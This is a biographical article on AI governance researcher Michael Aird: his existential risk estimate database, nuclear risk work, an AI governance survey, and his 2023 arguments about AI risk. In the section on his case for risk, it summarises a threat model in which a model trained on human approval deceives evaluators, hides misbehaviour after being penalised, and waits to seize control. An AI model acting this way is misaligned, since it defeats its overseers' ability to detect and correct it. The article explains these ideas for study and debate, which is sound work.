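# Michael Aird: career and public views, from Convergence Analysis to Rethink Priorities, RAND and Longview Philanthropy

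## From psychology and teaching to Convergence Analysis

Michael Aird works on reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. He is AI Program Director at Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and a board member of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, according to his MATS biography, *Michael Aird*. He came to the field around 2020 from psychology research and school teaching, and he published much of his early work on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name MichaelA.

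Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others and act on them, and the EA Forum is its main public discussion site. Many people in the movement accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. AI governance covers the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them.

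### The 2018 study of political fact-checking

Aird's psychology paper, *Does truth matter to voters?* (2018), examined whether voters care when a politician turns out to have said false things. During the 2016 US election campaign, Briony Swire and colleagues had shown Americans fact-checks of statements by Donald Trump. The fact-checks changed what both supporters and opponents believed about the statements, but not their feelings towards Trump or their intentions to vote for him. Voters may not have minded the falsehoods, but Swire's participants had seen four true statements and four false ones, so the credit for the truths might have offset the damage from the falsehoods. To find out, Aird, Ecker and colleagues, including Swire, Adam Berinsky and Stephan Lewandowsky, varied the ratio of true to false statements.

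They recruited 455 people in Australia, 100 of them undergraduates and the rest online, and analysed data from the 370 who passed checks of attention and basic political knowledge. Each participant saw real statements by one politician, either Bill Shorten, then leader of the Labor party, or Malcolm Turnbull, then prime minister and leader of the Liberal party. Half the participants saw four falsehoods and four truths, and the other half saw four falsehoods and one truth. They rated their belief in each statement, read a short fact-check of it, and rated it again. Before and after this task, they also rated how likely they were to vote for the politician, how warmly they felt towards him and how often he was accurate.

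Corrections sharply reduced belief in the falsehoods, and affirmations raised belief in the truths. Left-wing participants were initially more inclined to believe Shorten's falsehoods than Turnbull's, but after the corrections belief in both was about equally low. Feelings towards the politicians depended on the ratio of falsehoods to truths. Among participants who saw mostly falsehoods, the average rating fell from 0.48 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

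The evidence on voting intention is less direct because Aird and colleagues combined it with feelings and perceived accuracy into one score for "support". They had planned in advance to do this if the three measures moved closely together, which they did. Support fell in the four-to-one group and showed no significant change in the balanced group. A further analysis suggested that people who thought a politician inaccurate liked him less, and that this dislike explained their reluctance to vote for him. That analysis used only ratings taken at the same time, after the fact-checks, so its results are consistent with this causal order but do not establish it. The researchers also measured everything within minutes and did not know how large a drop in support it takes to change an actual vote. The effect was smaller in an unpublished follow-up in the United States with statements by Trump and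 Bernie Sanders, where feelings fell only from 0.45 to 0.43.

Aird left psychology. In his 2020 introduction on the EA Forum, he wrote that he had also taught at a high school and won a stand-up comedy award, the Golden Doustie, which he estimated about 30 people in the world would have heard of.

### Convergence Analysis

That introduction describes him as a "researcher/writer" with Convergence Analysis, a small group working on existential risk strategy. Convergence Analysis dates its origins to a research collaboration between David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain that ran from 2017 to 2021. The collaboration published some of its findings on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and advised individuals and groups. It later relaunched as an institute for research on AI scenarios and governance, with Kristoffersson as chief executive. The founders called their subject "strategy research". The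 group wanted to understand how advanced technologies in general could endanger civilisation and which ways of reducing the danger deserved effort.

As a "researcher/writer" at Convergence, Aird wrote Forum posts that gathered scattered ideas, sorted them and made them easier to use. He wrote the posts for Convergence but marked the opinions as his own, and Kristoffersson commented on drafts. Aird thought the movement had neglected this kind of work. In 2020 he wrote that there seemed to be many easy gains in making summaries and collections, and he encouraged others to try it.

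### The database of existential risk estimates

Aird announced the best-known of these collections on 15 April 2020 in *Database of existential risk estimates*. It was a public spreadsheet of every numerical estimate he could find of existential risks or similarly extreme outcomes. By mid-2020 it held about 70 estimates, according to his proposal for a discussion session, *The importance and challenges of estimating existential risk*.

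Each row in Aird's (2020) spreadsheet gives the estimator's name, the year, what the person was estimating, the figure as a percentage and the source. Two further columns show whether Aird had properly read the source and whether an earlier academic collection by Beard and colleagues already included the figure. The last column is for caveats. For an estimate of about 10% by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, for instance, Aird copied Christiano's comment that he had made the number up.

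The main sheet is for unconditional estimates, which give a person's overall probability that something will happen. A separate sheet holds conditional estimates, which assume that some other event happens first. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future at about 20%. Multiplying the two gives the 10% overall risk from AI that Ord published in his book *The Precipice* (2020).

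Aird opened the post with a separate, blank spreadsheet that listed the same kinds of question, which anyone could copy and fill in before looking at other people's numbers. He worried about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. He was willing to bet that most of his readers had already seen the figures from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, in which Beard and colleagues counted only 13 participants. Yet Aird believed those figures had played a part in his own change of career, and he expected Ord's new estimates to have the same outsized influence for perhaps another dozen years. He also feared information cascades, in which people adopt a number because others have and the repetition is mistaken for evidence. Since most readers had already seen some estimates, he promised only "somewhat independent" answers from the blank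 sheet.

Aird thought the collection was useful because people were already making large decisions that depended on these probabilities, such as whether to work on AI, pandemics or nuclear war, mostly without having compared many estimates. He thought numbers were better than words like "plausible", perhaps much better. In a short conference talk that year, he pointed out that a "remote possibility" might mean one in a hundred or one in a billion, and that a donor could ignore only the second. The collection also showed disagreement that readers would miss if they saw only one well-known estimate. For existential risk from AI, Aird recorded 0.05% from James Fodor, who was considering only one route to catastrophe, and an estimate a thousand times higher, 50%, from Buck Shlegeris.

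He raised most of the objections himself. He noted that there are no past human extinctions to learn from, that many of the estimates were quick guesses, and that the people who offer them tend to be those already worried about the subject, which may select for pessimism. Research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock had also found expert forecasts often unreliable even a few years ahead. Three months earlier, writing as MichaelA (2020), Aird had discussed seven possible drawbacks of using numbers in *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities*, including overconfidence and anchoring. He was not persuaded that the risk of overconfidence favoured avoiding numbers, because a forecaster who uses them can at least give a wide range and show how far the answer depends on each assumption. He conceded more to the objection about anchoring, which he thought applied most strongly to making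 estimates public.

The database makes estimates public. Aird's remedy was to include so many differing estimates that their anchoring effects would partly cancel out. This is the weakest part of his case. Errors cancel out when they are independent, but Aird warned in the notes at the front of the spreadsheet that these probably were not, because many of the estimators had seen each other's figures or talked at length. The collection is good evidence of how much informed people disagree, but an average of its estimates would deserve much less trust.

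False precision also bothered Aird. Ord had written that each of his estimates could easily be a factor of three too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird first joked, "Only a factor of 3?!", then said seriously that a person might reasonably be unsure even of the order of magnitude on this subject. One commenter replied that rounding to the nearest power of ten produces a margin of about three, since the halfway point on a logarithmic scale is √10, or roughly 3.16. That may well be where Ord's margin came from, but it does not explain how anyone could know the right power of ten.

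The estimates are also often of different things. Two entries on AI are both 5%. One is the median answer from the 2008 conference, for human extinction by 2100 as a result of "superintelligent AI". The other comes from a 2017 survey of AI experts and has no deadline. It is for a long-run impact on humanity from "high-level machine intelligence" that is "extremely bad (e.g. extinction)", which includes disasters other than extinction.

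Suppose, for illustration, that a conference participant thought there was an even chance of superintelligent AI arriving by 2100. An overall extinction risk of 5% would then imply a 10% risk if it did arrive. For a survey respondent who was sure that high-level machine intelligence would come eventually, an overall risk of 5% would also be the risk given its arrival, and that figure includes outcomes short of extinction. The participant would therefore think the technology at least twice as likely to kill everyone, even though the spreadsheet would show 5% for both. Ord's 10% covers existential catastrophe of any kind by 2120 from "unaligned AI", but Aird could not tell whether Ord meant only systems that seize control against their makers' wishes or also, for example, obedient systems used by a malicious group. Aird reasoned that if Ord had left out the second kind, the total risk from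 AI could be higher than 10%.

Aird met these difficulties again in 2021, when he compared a new survey with the estimates in the database. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment, had asked people at several AI safety organisations how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The 44 respondents gave a median answer of 30% and a mean of about 40%. Aird had publicly predicted lower numbers. He found that the results ranked about fourth highest among some 15 estimates, above Ord's, Christiano's and his own but below Shlegeris's. He warned readers to take the comparison with "oodles of salt" because the definitions varied so much, but the gap still puzzled him, since a survey of 44 people, many from the same organisations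 as the earlier estimators, ought to have landed near the middle.

Someone suggested that people hold back their high estimates in public. Aird replied that three earlier surveys had produced lower figures even though they were anonymous too. He leaned towards thinking that something about this survey had either attracted pessimists or encouraged high answers, though he could not say what. A second survey that year gave this some support, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23% among 75 respondents. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in the first survey, with an average answer of 80%, but only 1 of 43 in the second. Leaving out MIRI staff and everyone who gave no affiliation lowered the first survey's mean to about 28%, but its median fell only from 30% to 26%, so MIRI's presence explains at most part of the difference.

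Aird built the database within four months of his first Forum post. He later judged it one of his most useful posts and thought it "kind of crazy" that nothing very like it had existed before, given how simple it was to make. He was more critical of the accompanying article, which he found meandering and too self-doubting. He said that if he wrote it again he would probably discuss "hedge drift", the way a claim loses its qualifications as people repeat it. This can easily happen to percentages in a table. One commenter, preparing a report on existential risks for a think tank at the Estonian parliament, found sources in the database that were new to them, and the research group AI Impacts drew heavily on it for a page of AI risk estimates. Aird last updated the spreadsheet on 1 May 2023.

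### Crucial questions, moral uncertainty and the Center on Long-Term Risk

On 29 July 2020, Aird posted "Crucial questions for longtermists" for Convergence, an attempt to list what longtermists might need to know besides how large each risk is. In a draft, he described the collection as an aid to thought, a kind of research agenda and a structured reading list. He looked for questions whose answers might change what longtermists do, especially those that explain why people with the same broad aim choose different strategies. He left out anything on which practically all longtermists agree.

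The list breaks large questions into smaller ones. "How much should longtermists prioritise AI?" leads to how high the existential risk from AI is, how hard AI safety is as a technical problem, and whether other people would handle safety and governance adequately without longtermists' help. That last question leads to whether companies will solve safety problems anyway because unsafe products are less useful. Other branches cover which kinds of AI governance work matter most and whether work meant to reduce the risk could speed up AI development. Aird stopped at a level of detail he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. On nuclear war, for example, he asked whether attackers would aim at weapons or at cities, but not which cities. The draft doesn't answer its questions, but it was useful because it let two people who disagreed find where their reasoning differed.

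It also took longtermism as given and set aside most moral questions. Aird wrote about those separately, in posts on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act without knowing which moral view is correct. For example, someone unsure whether animals matter as much as people still has to decide where to give money. In his Forum introduction, Aird listed moral uncertainty first among the topics people could talk to him about, adding that he was not an expert on any of them.

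One question on the longtermist list was whether AI could cause suffering on a vast scale. That is close to the main concern of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to reduce suffering in the long-term future. The center's *Summer Research Fellowship* brings in researchers each year to work under supervision and develop their careers, typically in London for two months between June and September. Aird did research at the center, but the public biographies do not call it a fellowship or give its dates. IAPS's *Michael Aird*, from the institute he later co-directed, lists only a past position there, and Rethink Priorities' *Senior Research Manager Michael Aird on Hear This Idea* places his research for the center, like his work for Convergence, before he joined Rethink Priorities.

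## At Rethink Priorities: nuclear risk research, then the AI governance team

Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that advises funders and charities, mostly within effective altruism, on where their money and effort would do the most good. It hired Aird in 2020. Rethink Priorities (2020) listed him in its report on that year as an associate researcher and one of five new research staff, but did not give the month he started. He had started by 13 December, when co-director Marcus Davis introduced the staff in *Ask Rethink Priorities Anything (AMA)* (2020). The organisation then had 16 people and had spent 72% of its time that year on animal welfare and 8% on longtermism, which it was restarting with three new hires.

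Aird was also a Research Scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a centre at the University of Oxford that studied existential risk. The dates of this job are less clear, since neither Longview's biography nor Aird's own EA Forum profile gives a start or an end. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the scholars' programme, described it in *AMA* as two years in which junior researchers could explore a subject, and took applications until 13 September 2020. Davis did not mention FHI when he listed Aird's earlier employers that December. In May 2021, Aird referred to "either of my current jobs", without naming them, in *MichaelA's Quick takes* (2019), a running thread of short posts. He most likely joined FHI at about the same time as he joined Rethink Priorities, or soon after, and held both jobs for part of 2021. His profile also says that his earlier research at the Center on Long-Term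 Risk was a summer fellowship.

### Nuclear risk

From late 2020 to late 2021, Aird spent about half his time studying how much money the effective altruism movement should put into reducing nuclear risk, and what it should fund. What to fund depends partly on the goal of the work. In *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk* (2022), he distinguished, among other goals, between blocking the foreseeable routes from nuclear war to lasting harm and reducing vaguer, indirect effects on the long-term future. One foreseeable route is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the climate and ruins harvests. Elsewhere he noted that some people work on nuclear risk mainly to build skills for AI governance, and he excluded them from his estimates of how many people should work on nuclear risk for its own sake.

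Aird turned to forecasters for the probabilities. Rethink Priorities and Metaculus, a website that publishes people's forecasts and scores their accuracy, opened a tournament on 22 June 2021 with $2,500 in prizes. Aird wrote the announcement, in which Rethink Priorities (2021) promised to use the forecasts in its research and send some directly to decision-makers. The questions covered eight topics, including how a nuclear conflict might start and escalate, how it might affect climate and food, and the size of states' arsenals.

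The organisers later split the project into three, according to Metaculus' *Nuclear Risk Tournament* (2021). The tournament kept the short-term questions, all due to resolve by the end of January 2024. The long-range questions, mostly about 2030, 2035 or 2050, moved to a separate project without the original prize money. The third, an essay competition called the Szilard Prize, offered $1,000 for entries that used at least three of the long-range forecasts. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Metaculus temporarily made the tournament private while it reviewed its security.

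Short-term questions let the organisers find out who forecasts well, but they reveal little about the rare events that mattered most to Aird. Suppose one forecaster gives a nuclear attack a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If no attack happens, the two get almost the same score, although one thinks an attack is ten times as likely. Aird listed the limits of forecasting catastrophes among the possible topics for discussion after his talk with Metaculus, *Nuclear risk research, forecasting, and impact*.

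Aird did not finish the research. On 8 April 2022, he and Will Aldred published *Nuclear risk research ideas*, the introduction to a series of projects that he hoped other people would take up. Aird had written most of it in late 2021 and had not revised it after the invasion of Ukraine. He rated 11 projects for importance, tractability, neglectedness and "outsourceability", meaning how well it would work to pay or persuade researchers outside the movement to do them. Only two got the top rating for importance. One was the effect of nuclear conflict on climate, farming and famine. The other was which "intermediate goals" were the right ones, meaning aims narrower than "reduce nuclear risk" but broader than a single campaign, such as renewing a particular arms treaty. Aird soon asked people working on AI the same question.

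By then he thought he was probably among the 5 to 20 people in the movement with the best-informed views on these questions. His 90% ranges for what the movement should devote to nuclear risk still ran from 2 to 1,000 people and from $200,000 to $100 million a year. These were ranges for what he expected to believe after someone had done another year of full-time research, and he admitted that they felt "fairly made-up". He was more confident that a funder such as Longview, his later employer, should hire a grantmaker for nuclear risk, a view he had reached before he learned that Longview intended to do so.

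One reader replied that most nuclear risk reduction looked hopeless because the great powers would not give up missile silos, missile defences or tactical weapons. The reader welcomed the movement's shift towards AI. Aird's tractability scores rate how feasible the research is, not whether governments would act on it, so they do not address this objection. Only the project on intermediate goals, which he left to others, could do so.

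Some of the posts came out much later. In April 2023, Aird published *Research project idea*, on technologies that could make nuclear weapons more dangerous, to give people on summer fellowships a list of topics to choose from. He and Aldred had also explored the subject in *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*, where they warned that the work was shallow and had been checked less thoroughly than was usual at Rethink Priorities. A research fellowship in Cambridge recommended the list of topics to applicants in *Nuclear Risk Overview*. This is weak evidence of outside interest, because Aldred led the Cambridge effective altruism group's work on nuclear risk.

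### Advice for researchers, and a role in grantmaking

Aird wrote a series of posts, "Improving the EA-aligned research pipeline", about how the movement could find and train more researchers. In May 2021 he added notes from a conversation with a research assistant who believed he had learned more in that job than he would have in a doctorate. The senior researcher he worked for needed his literature reviews, and so had a strong reason to give quick, careful feedback. But the assistant got no practice in choosing projects and had no published work under his own name. Aird had now heard from two people who had done such jobs. Both were very positive, and he wondered whether the movement should recommend research assistant jobs about as often as doctorates.

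Another assistant, at a large research university, replied that everything depends on the supervisor, that bad supervisors are common, and that applicants struggle to spot them in advance. Aird accepted the point. Two satisfied assistants were weak evidence, especially since both worked for researchers they admired.

The same week, he shared his reading notes on high-impact research, which covered how to find important questions, choose between them and trace what the answers might change. He warned that he had only about six months of full-time experience in academic research and a year in longtermist research. For people looking for work, he kept a post of recommended resources on research careers and linked to it from his profile, beside lists of jobs and funders. According to Rethink Priorities, he used his first interview with the podcast Hear This Idea to discuss whether people who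 want their research to matter should stay in academia and how they could start looking for jobs elsewhere.

Aird's profile also lists him as a guest fund manager at the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that support the movement. He still listed the role in 2023 but gave no starting date.

### The AI Governance and Strategy team

Aird said he left nuclear research mainly because someone had offered Rethink Priorities a large grant to build an AI governance team. He and his manager agreed that he should help manage it. He added that he lacked some of the knowledge the nuclear projects needed, in fields such as national security and climate modelling.

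In its report on 2021, Rethink Priorities (2021) said it had begun hiring for its AI governance team, which would take on projects for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. Its staff list that November shows Aird partway through his move from nuclear risk to AI governance, with his subjects given as "Nuclear war, AI governance and strategy". By mid-2023 he was a senior research manager and co-led the team with Amanda El-Dakhakhni.

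Aird described the AI governance team's work in a second podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk* (2023). The team had about eight people, and a few others did related work. Aird guessed that the team made up about a tenth of the field. This did not reassure him, because a little over three years earlier he had been teaching low-level maths at a high school. His interviewer put the field at about 200 people, which would make the team's share about 4%.

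One of them, Ben Cottier, studied how advances in large language models spread, including how soon other developers match an advance, how they do it, and what could slow them down. This spread affects how many companies or states will be able to build the most capable systems, and so how many would have to agree to any limits. Another researcher studied the likely effects of the October 2022 US controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

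Other projects resembled the collecting Aird had done at Convergence. The team was building a database of policies that might reduce AI risk and that the US government could adopt within five to ten years. Aird found it odd that nobody had written down all the options before, and thought the field was too small for anyone to have got round to it. The team was also compiling safety measures that AI companies might plausibly agree to soon, in a form it could show the companies. It had held a summit where researchers and practitioners discussed strategy. In June 2023 it was hiring for compute governance, which is policy that works through the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI.

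### The survey on intermediate goals

The team's most ambitious attempt to find out what the field thought was a survey that Open Philanthropy commissioned. Aird and his colleague Max Räuker announced it on 17 March 2023 in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023). They thought the field lacked "strategic clarity", in that people agreed that AI was dangerous but did not know which aims were worth pursuing. In October and November 2022 they sent questions to 229 people they believed were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) replied. Aird thought the respondents had each spent several hours on it.

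Respondents first described their "theory of victory", the main high-level plan they would propose for how humanity could manage transformative AI to bring about lasting good outcomes. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Respondents then rated 53 intermediate goals and could suggest others. MichaelA and MaxRa defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. They gave the example of better or cheaper malaria vaccines in global health. Finally, respondents estimated how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was and when transformative AI would arrive.

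Aird and Räuker asked readers to follow a policy on sharing the report's contents, but Aird discussed many of the results on Hear This Idea. He described five leading theories of victory, drawn partly from the survey and partly from what he knew of the field:

- a set of international institutions that monitor AI development and stop unsafe projects, much as treaties and inspectors limit nuclear weapons;
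- a similar regime led by the United States and its allies, with tools such as export controls;
- leading AI companies that put safety first, coordinate with each other and press for their good practices to become law;
- a single company that builds an AI system just capable enough to end the immediate danger and uses it to do so;
- many overlapping precautions and better institutions, with no single plan.

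He did not say how many respondents favoured each plan, so the list shows which ones people took seriously but not which was most popular.

For each intermediate goal, the survey asked how respondents would feel if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on it for at least five years. The most popular goals included securing and monitoring the world's very large clusters of AI chips, and convincing people in leading companies in democracies that highly advanced AI poses massive threats. Respondents also favoured more US or British government spending on security features in AI chips, better coordination between the leading companies, and lower odds of war between great powers. The top 15 or so also included making AI companies liable for harm from their products, publishing research more cautiously, and improving a database of AI accidents.

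They disliked the idea of the US or British government spending more on AI research in general. Aird and Räuker had expected this. People worried about AI risk were already pursuing some goals that the two thought were bad, so they included those goals to be able to show these people that most of the field disagreed.

The survey measured uncertainty in two ways. It asked each person how likely they were to change a rating after a fair amount of further research or debate, and the average answer was near the middle of the scale. It also showed how much people's ratings differed. Aird recalled a standard deviation of about 1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3, and took this to suggest an "okay amount of consensus". That seems generous, since two people one standard deviation either side of the average would be 2.6 points apart, nearly the distance from indifference to the greatest enthusiasm. Aird also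 said that the spread looked fairly large on the charts, and that his impression from outside the survey was of quite a lot of disagreement.

The ratings are also limited by the wording of the main question, which asked respondents what a careful funder might achieve. Aird warned that they would probably expect other people to do harm by pursuing some of the same goals. Many respondents presumably worked in organisations that Open Philanthropy supported, which may have made them more willing to trust its spending. The team left out most work to expand the field, which it considered obviously useful, so the absence of such work from the top of the list is not evidence against its value.

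According to Aird, the median respondent gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2042. He contrasted this with a large survey of machine learning experts, whose answers pointed to about 2060. People who worry about AI risk are likely to expect powerful AI sooner, so the choice of respondents may explain some of the 18-year gap.

### Objections to the survey

At first, anyone who wanted to read the results had to request access to a folder. Two days after the announcement, a reader asked why the summary was not in the post. Another replied that the report explained why, which Aird later confirmed. He was probably worried about drawing attention to risky ideas, since he said on the podcast that every goal on the list could plausibly backfire. On 24 July 2023 he opened the folder to anyone with the link, writing that his view of the risks and benefits had changed and that the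 folder had apparently reached the limit on people he could add individually. He said he had approved every request, generally within a day.

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum much used by AI safety researchers, made a more basic criticism. The commenter argued that a survey cannot replace the thinking needed to find good intermediate goals, which means reasoning backwards from the final aim, looking for the main obstacles, gathering the available options and looking for flaws in each idea. A survey can, however, create common knowledge, so that people know what others think and know that others know it too.

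The survey's results partly support the criticism. Aird said that the goals respondents suggested were typically vaguer than the 53 his team had written, so the team had devised most of the goals before surveying anyone. But he and Räuker had aimed mainly to widen the range of options people considered and to show where further research would help, and the ratings of uncertainty were well suited to the second aim. The commenter's concession is more awkward for them, because if a survey's chief value is common knowledge, making this one available only by request for four months reduced that value.

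Aird himself regretted the timing. Most people replied after the October export controls but before the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that was a major source of money for the movement. All replied before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. ChatGPT and what followed opened policy opportunities that respondents had not foreseen, and Aird thought later readers might find some omissions odd. Some respondents had been keen on public advocacy, which surprised him at the time but would have been unremarkable by mid-2023.

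He still thought the report was a good second step for people who already knew the basics of AI governance. Two training programmes had put it on their reading lists, and a newcomer to the field told him it had shown them how much there was to do. He suggested that the team might repeat the survey in a year or two. The team later became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whose researchers returned to the team's first question in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*. In it, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compared high-level plans for avoiding an AI takeover, wars over AI and the concentration of power.

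## What he argued about AI risk in 2023

Aird's fullest public account of why he worked on AI is his June 2023 interview with Hear This Idea, which lasted about three and a half hours. He first became interested in helping others through concern about malaria and extreme poverty, and in 2023 he thought work on engineered pandemics was about as valuable as work on AI. He described himself as a generalist who knew a little about many things. He said that he was not a technical AI expert and that it was debatable whether he was even an expert on AI governance. He told listeners not to be convinced by his summary alone and referred them to other people's work for the evidence.

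### The case in five steps

Aird began by claiming that AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Humans brought that about, and humans are arrangements of atoms, so he saw no reason why only a biological arrangement could have such effects. One example was a system as good at research as the best scientists. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that could train one could then run a great many copies, and would in effect have a huge new scientific workforce.

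Second, he argued that skilled, well-funded companies, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, were trying to build this kind of AI. Third, he thought one of them would probably succeed unless some other disaster, such as a pandemic, came first. He believed any really good future would include such AI, but he saw no reason to hurry. Fourth, he argued that such AI could plausibly arrive within ten years and was likely to arrive within 50.

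The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. Aird thought an existential catastrophe plausible once such systems exist, because the easiest way to build them would be unsafe without added safeguards. He credited this to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, she imagined a company that trains one large model on many difficult tasks and rewards it when human evaluators approve of the results.

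People sometimes approve of wrong answers. If an evaluator firmly believes something false, a model gains reward by giving the answer the evaluator expects and loses it by telling the truth. A capable enough model would learn to predict what people will approve of, including their mistakes, and training would reinforce this behavior. Aird stressed that this requires no malice or consciousness, only accurate predictions of which answers earn reward.

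While people remain in control, the damage is limited, because the model does best by appearing helpful and safe. Cotra worried more about what would happen once the company had many copies working on science and technology faster than anyone could follow. The model might then get more reward, or more of whatever else it had come to pursue, by seizing control and stopping people from taking it back. If the company caught an early attempt and penalised it, the model might just learn to wait for a better opportunity.

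Cotra concluded that a takeover was more likely than not under three assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, they take only basic precautions against takeover, and this way of training keeps working until models can do frontier science on their own. Aird recalled the first two in the interview and forgot the third. The omission matters because Cotra considered the third assumption plausible but did not defend it, and someone who expects such training to stall could accept the rest of her argument without alarm. She adopted the other two to find out what would happen if nobody made a special effort, without claiming they were true.

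There is now some evidence for part of the mechanism, the idea that training can reward concealment. Cotra returned to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about two and a half years after her 2023 interview there. The host, Rob Wiblin, said research had since largely borne out her warning that models may respond to training against bad behaviour by hiding it better. This research is much weaker evidence that models would go on to seize control.

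Aird saw other dangers besides takeover. A system could do what its operator wanted and still ruin the future if the operator wanted something terrible. People might also hand so much of the economy to AI assistants that nobody understood or steered it any longer. He thought the field should for now focus mostly on systems that act against everyone's wishes, since getting a system to do what at least one person wants is roughly the first problem to solve.

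### His forecasts and the date he planned for

Aird's best guess was a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2040, though he would not have been shocked if it took five years, or 120. He drew on a review by the research group Epoch, which had weighed several forecasting methods and reached similar numbers. One of the methods is based mainly on how long people have been trying to build such AI without success, with little regard to the technology itself.

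Some later forecasts give earlier dates than Aird's. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra expected that by the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at any task they can do remotely from a computer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers three possible dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027 (short timelines), 2035 (medium) and 2045 (long). It doesn't say how likely each is. Aird's 2040 would fall between medium and long. These milestones would probably come somewhat before AI had transformed the world, so the forecasts differ from Aird's by less than the dates suggest.

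Aird put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about 25%. He gave this figure little weight because he had not thought about it much. He had based it mostly on other people's views, so it would add little independent evidence to his database of estimates.

He also warned that a 25% risk could reflect uncertainty about an outcome that was already settled. Aligning AI with human intentions might turn out to be easy, or too hard for the people working on it, and nobody could yet tell which. In the extreme case, a 25% risk could mean a one-in-four chance that humanity was already doomed and a three-in-four chance that it was already safe, and work on the problem would achieve nothing either way. Aird did not believe the outcome was that fixed, and thought the first few hundred people to work on the problem could do a fair amount of good.

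In his own decisions, he acted roughly as if there were a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2030, although this was not his actual estimate. He reasoned that his work would matter more if it came soon, because fewer people would have had time to join the field and society would be less prepared.

As an invented example, suppose the chance of transformative AI by 2030 is 25%, and a year of Aird's work is worth three times as much if it arrives by then. The early case gets a weight of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the later case gets 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The two cases therefore deserve equal attention, as though each had a 50% probability.

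Whether the multiplier should be three, or even more than one, depends on the work. Forethought accepts that the problem is more neglected and takeover more likely if AI comes early. But a later date gives people time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. Forethought also estimates that a future without AI takeover is worth 30% to 50% more if AI research is automated in 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because the early date makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. At the top of that range, cutting the risk of takeover by 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 case would do as much good as cutting it by one point in the 2035 case.

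Forethought describes these estimates as rough. It considers it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would do the most good by focusing on early dates, while funders would do better to focus on somewhat later ones. If so, Aird's planning date suited his work as a research manager in 2023 better than it suits his current work as a grantmaker.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that there is too little evidence to pin down a date for AI's arrival and that people should plan for the whole range. A commenter on the EA Forum version gave a reason to lean towards early dates anyway. They expected work aimed at an early arrival to remain useful if AI took longer, and thought that work aimed at a late arrival transferred less well.

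Aird's figures are from mid-2023. Since then he has worked at RAND and Longview, and AI has progressed rapidly for more than three years, so the figures are a poor guide to what he believes now.

### Whether companies would protect themselves

His interviewers asked why companies would not solve the problem themselves, since a company that builds a dangerous system puts its own profits at risk and its chief executive could die along with everyone else.

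Aird replied that the company would bear only a small part of the harm. A reckless decision might add one percentage point to the risk rather than making disaster certain, and an executive might accept a 1% chance of dying in exchange for great wealth, much as drivers accept a small risk to get to work. But an extra 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, before counting the future generations that mattered most to Aird. Competition makes restraint even harder, because if one company holds back, a rival may take the same risk anyway.

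Cotra gave a reason to doubt the companies even if they are not selfish. A model that uses prejudiced language or deletes a customer's code is hard to sell, so developers will work to fix such faults. She thought human feedback and obvious safety measures could fix them well enough to make the product viable without addressing the risk of AI takeover. A company could then sincerely believe its models were safe.

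None of this shows that companies will be reckless. Aird listed several ways things might go well: companies might agree to slow down, governments might force them to, or chip makers might refuse to supply them. He claimed only that it would be crazy to be more than 99% sure of a good outcome if nobody made it their goal. That is enough to justify some people working on the problem, but not to determine how many should.

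### Research, action and the unilateralist's curse

Aird took more seriously the objection that people should stay away from AI risk work because nobody can tell whether a particular effort will help or do harm. He agreed that people close to the important decisions can make the risk worse, in a way that an optometrist who has never heard of it hardly can. While making grants and advising researchers, he often saw projects that could easily backfire.

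Companies and governments may find a hasty policy hard to reverse. A warning about how powerful AI could become may inspire an entrepreneur to build it first. A course that teaches machine learning to future safety researchers may speed up AI development. A campaign that sounds left-wing or right-wing may turn half the public against it. Aird worried most about irreversible mistakes.

But he thought it made no sense to leave the field for something far less important just because the right course was unclear, and that the sensible response was to try to find out. He roughly guessed that people had spent only about 200 person-years on what would be good for the long-term future, far less than on most sciences, so he thought it was too early to call the question unanswerable. He also thought it reasonable to switch to pandemics or nuclear war if it seemed clearer how to help there.

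This answer depends on research reducing the uncertainty. When an interviewer asked for evidence that it would, Aird offered only a strong presumption that careful thought helps to some extent, and said that how much it helps was a big question. He also mentioned that he led a research team, which gave him an interest in the answer.

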